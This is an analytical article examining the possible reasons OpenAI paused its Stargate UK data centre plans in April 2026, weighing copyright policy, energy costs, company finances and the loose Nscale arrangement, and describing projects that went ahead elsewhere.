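OpenAI did not name any rules in its published statement. Most journalists assumed it meant copyright, and some reported this as fact. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI "cited" unresolved questions about AI and copyright, and Computer Weekly listed copyright among OpenAI's stated concerns. But TechRadar noted that OpenAI had not given specifics and described copyright as one possibility. eWeek reported a similar suggestion from the BBC.

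The copyright dispute is about AI training, since developers train language models by copying enormous quantities of text, much of which belongs to authors and publishers. British ministers originally planned an exemption that would let developers do this without asking permission. Musicians including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against it. In late March 2026, according to Computer Weekly, the government adopted a holding position that did not give developers open access to copyrighted works.

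Copyright is a plausible reason, since OpenAI paused the project about two weeks after the government backed away from the copyright exemption. The company would have preferred the exemption, and may have taken the retreat as a sign that Britain was becoming less welcoming to AI companies.

Stargate UK was meant for running finished models, which OpenAI could train in the United States under American law. A British law against selling models trained on unlicensed work would have applied equally if OpenAI had served British customers from Texas. Copyright would have directly affected the project only if OpenAI had later wanted to train models on the British machines.

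Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, told Computer Weekly that citing regulation was "laughable" because the rest of Europe had similar rules and copyright disputes. He thought energy costs, wider economic risks and OpenAI's "overstretched" investment plans were more likely reasons. His argument is reasonable for regulation in general but weaker for copyright, because European Union law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owners opt out, which is close to what British ministers originally wanted.

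Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which promotes open technology, told Computing that copyright might be the real reason or "a convenient excuse". She also thought several years of consultation without a decision had hurt both technology companies and creative workers.

OpenAI may have been thinking of other rules, such as those on planning and grid connections, which affect data centres much more directly than copyright does. Chris Holmes, a Conservative peer, complained that Britain still had no general law on AI and that the government did not seem to be planning one for the King's Speech in May, which sets out new legislation. A company making a long-term investment might prefer a strict law to an unpredictable one. But neither problem was new in April, and OpenAI did not mention either.

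### Was OpenAI saving money?

Bloomberg linked the pause to OpenAI's finances, reporting that the company was reining in "ambitious spending plans" before an expected stock market listing. A company that lists must tell investors about its large long-term commitments, including rent. IET's *OpenAI halts UK data centre plans over energy and regulation concerns* points out that OpenAI had never made a profit. Investors were therefore likely to look closely at those commitments.

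OpenAI was also making cuts that had nothing to do with British electricity prices or copyright law. Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project* reports that the company was not planning to expand its main Stargate data centre in Texas and had recently closed its AI video app. It wanted to concentrate on coding and business customers, where it faced strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

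Bill McCluggage, a former deputy chief information officer for the British government, told Computer Weekly that the pause looked "less a sudden setback and more a calculated pause". He accepted that energy and copyright were real concerns but doubted that they fully explained the decision. He thought OpenAI was reducing its risks ahead of a stock market listing, at a time of rising construction costs, fragile chip supplies and reported disagreements over similar American projects. He also suggested that OpenAI might be using the pause to press ministers for clearer support.

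The wording of the statement is some evidence for the last suggestion. OpenAI tied its return to "the right conditions", which gave the government a reason to change energy and copyright policy. Such changes would be useful to the company whether or not the existing policies had caused the pause.

The main objection to the financial explanation is that OpenAI was not short of cash. The Next Web reported that it raised $122 billion in late March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. The first phase of Stargate UK might have cost about $1 billion, less than 1% of the amount raised, and OpenAI would have paid its share as rent over several years.

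OpenAI also kept pursuing very large projects in the United States, including the Ohio campus, so it was being selective rather than stopping all construction. The British project would have been easy to drop because it was small by OpenAI's standards and relatively expensive to run, and it had no publicly named customer.

### Was there anything to cancel?

The fourth explanation is that Stargate UK was never a firm enough commitment to need cancelling. OpenAI had promised only to explore a deal. By April, neither it nor Nscale had announced one, and there was no planning application at Cobalt Park.

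Existing buildings might still have had room for a first phase. Computer Weekly puts the park's current capacity at about 35 megawatts, twice the government's 2024 estimate for co-location data centres in the whole region, though the two figures may cover different types of data centre. If 35 megawatts is right, Nscale could have found 17 megawatts there only if about half the capacity had been free and suitable for the newest GPUs.

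Doubts about Nscale may have made OpenAI more cautious. Computing reports that some industry observers thought Nscale's construction delays had contributed to the decision. Those delays were at Loughton, but OpenAI would have relied on the same company, and the Guardian had published its report on the site only a few weeks earlier.

This explanation accounts well for how easily OpenAI could stop, but less well for why it stopped in April, since the plan had been just as loose in September. OpenAI may have acted then because the first-quarter deadline had passed without any GPUs and it needed an answer for reporters who would ask why.

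The plan also had some substance. NVIDIA said in its own release that the GPUs would be running by 2026, which would have been odd to publish if the company saw no chance of a deal.

### What had changed since September 2025?

OpenAI already knew about some of these problems when it announced Stargate UK in September. They might have contributed to the pause, but they cannot on their own explain why OpenAI was no longer willing to proceed in April.

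| Condition | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Already far more expensive than in the US or Norway | Rising because of the war with Iran, with a small discount promised from 2027 |
| Copyright | Ministers undecided after a long consultation | A holding position without the exemption developers wanted |
| OpenAI's finances | Unprofitable, and announcing projects in several countries | Unprofitable but newly funded, preparing to list and dropping some plans |
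| Contract with Nscale | None announced | None announced |

OpenAI's changed approach to spending is the most convincing explanation in the table. It would affect all the company's optional projects, and it fits the decision not to expand in Texas. The war made a British site less attractive at the same time. The timing of the copyright decision also fits, but that decision had little to do with what the GPUs were for.

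The most likely explanation is therefore that OpenAI began to choose its projects more carefully, Britain's energy costs put Stargate UK near the bottom of the list, and the lack of a contract meant OpenAI could drop it without penalty. This is an inference from the timing and from what OpenAI did elsewhere. The rent Nscale quoted or OpenAI's internal comparison of sites would be much better evidence, but neither is public.

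This explanation would be wrong if OpenAI never seriously intended to rent the GPUs, because then it did not change its mind in April. That is possible if ministers hurriedly arranged the project for Donald Trump's visit, as anonymous sources told the Guardian.

### What went ahead instead

Nscale kept building in other countries. The Next Web reports that the company invested €695 million in Portugal to supply 66,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, to a Microsoft data centre campus at Sines. That is more than twice as many GPUs as Stargate UK would have had at its largest. The €695 million is probably only part of the total cost, because it comes to about €10,500 per GPU, far too little to pay for the chips and a building.

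Nscale's project at Sines, in Portugal, is not evidence that anyone moved money out of the UK. The Next Web describes Portugal under the heading "Where the money went instead", and says Nscale found better energy prices and planning conditions there. But the customer was Microsoft, not OpenAI, so Nscale could have built at Sines even if OpenAI had gone ahead in Britain.

In Britain, Nscale was still working in July 2026 on a smaller project with NVIDIA and the telecoms company BT. They planned to install up to 14 megawatts of "sovereign" AI capacity at three existing BT sites, enough for about 6,400 GPUs at the Loughton ratio. The Next Web calls this a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised. It is a fraction of the 31,000-GPU version, but 14 megawatts is more than four-fifths of what the first phase would have needed.

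OpenAI paused Stargate UK, but BT and its partners, who also faced British electricity prices and regulations, went ahead with a plan of similar size. This suggests that British conditions did not rule out a project like the first phase of Stargate UK. However, BT and its partners had the advantage of using BT's existing buildings, and BT may have had cheaper power or customers willing to pay more.

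Other companies were still promising investments in June 2026, when AMD and Nebius, a cloud computing company, announced plans to invest in Britain at London Tech Week. It is too early to count these pledges as data centres. Computer Weekly's analysis of planned construction found that the government was not on course to reach its target of 6 gigawatts of AI-capable capacity by 2030.

OpenAI itself stayed in Britain, where it had about 100 staff in July 2025. In its April statement, it said that London was home to its largest research hub outside the United States and that it was hiring and expanding there. It also said it was still "delivering on the commitments" in its memorandum with the government by helping public services to use its models.

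OpenAI could do that work, such as supplying ChatGPT to the Ministry of Justice, without any GPUs in Britain. The memorandum's section on infrastructure had produced nothing OpenAI could cite. DSIT said in April that it was still working with the company on computing capacity, but neither announced a new site, a number of GPUs or a date.
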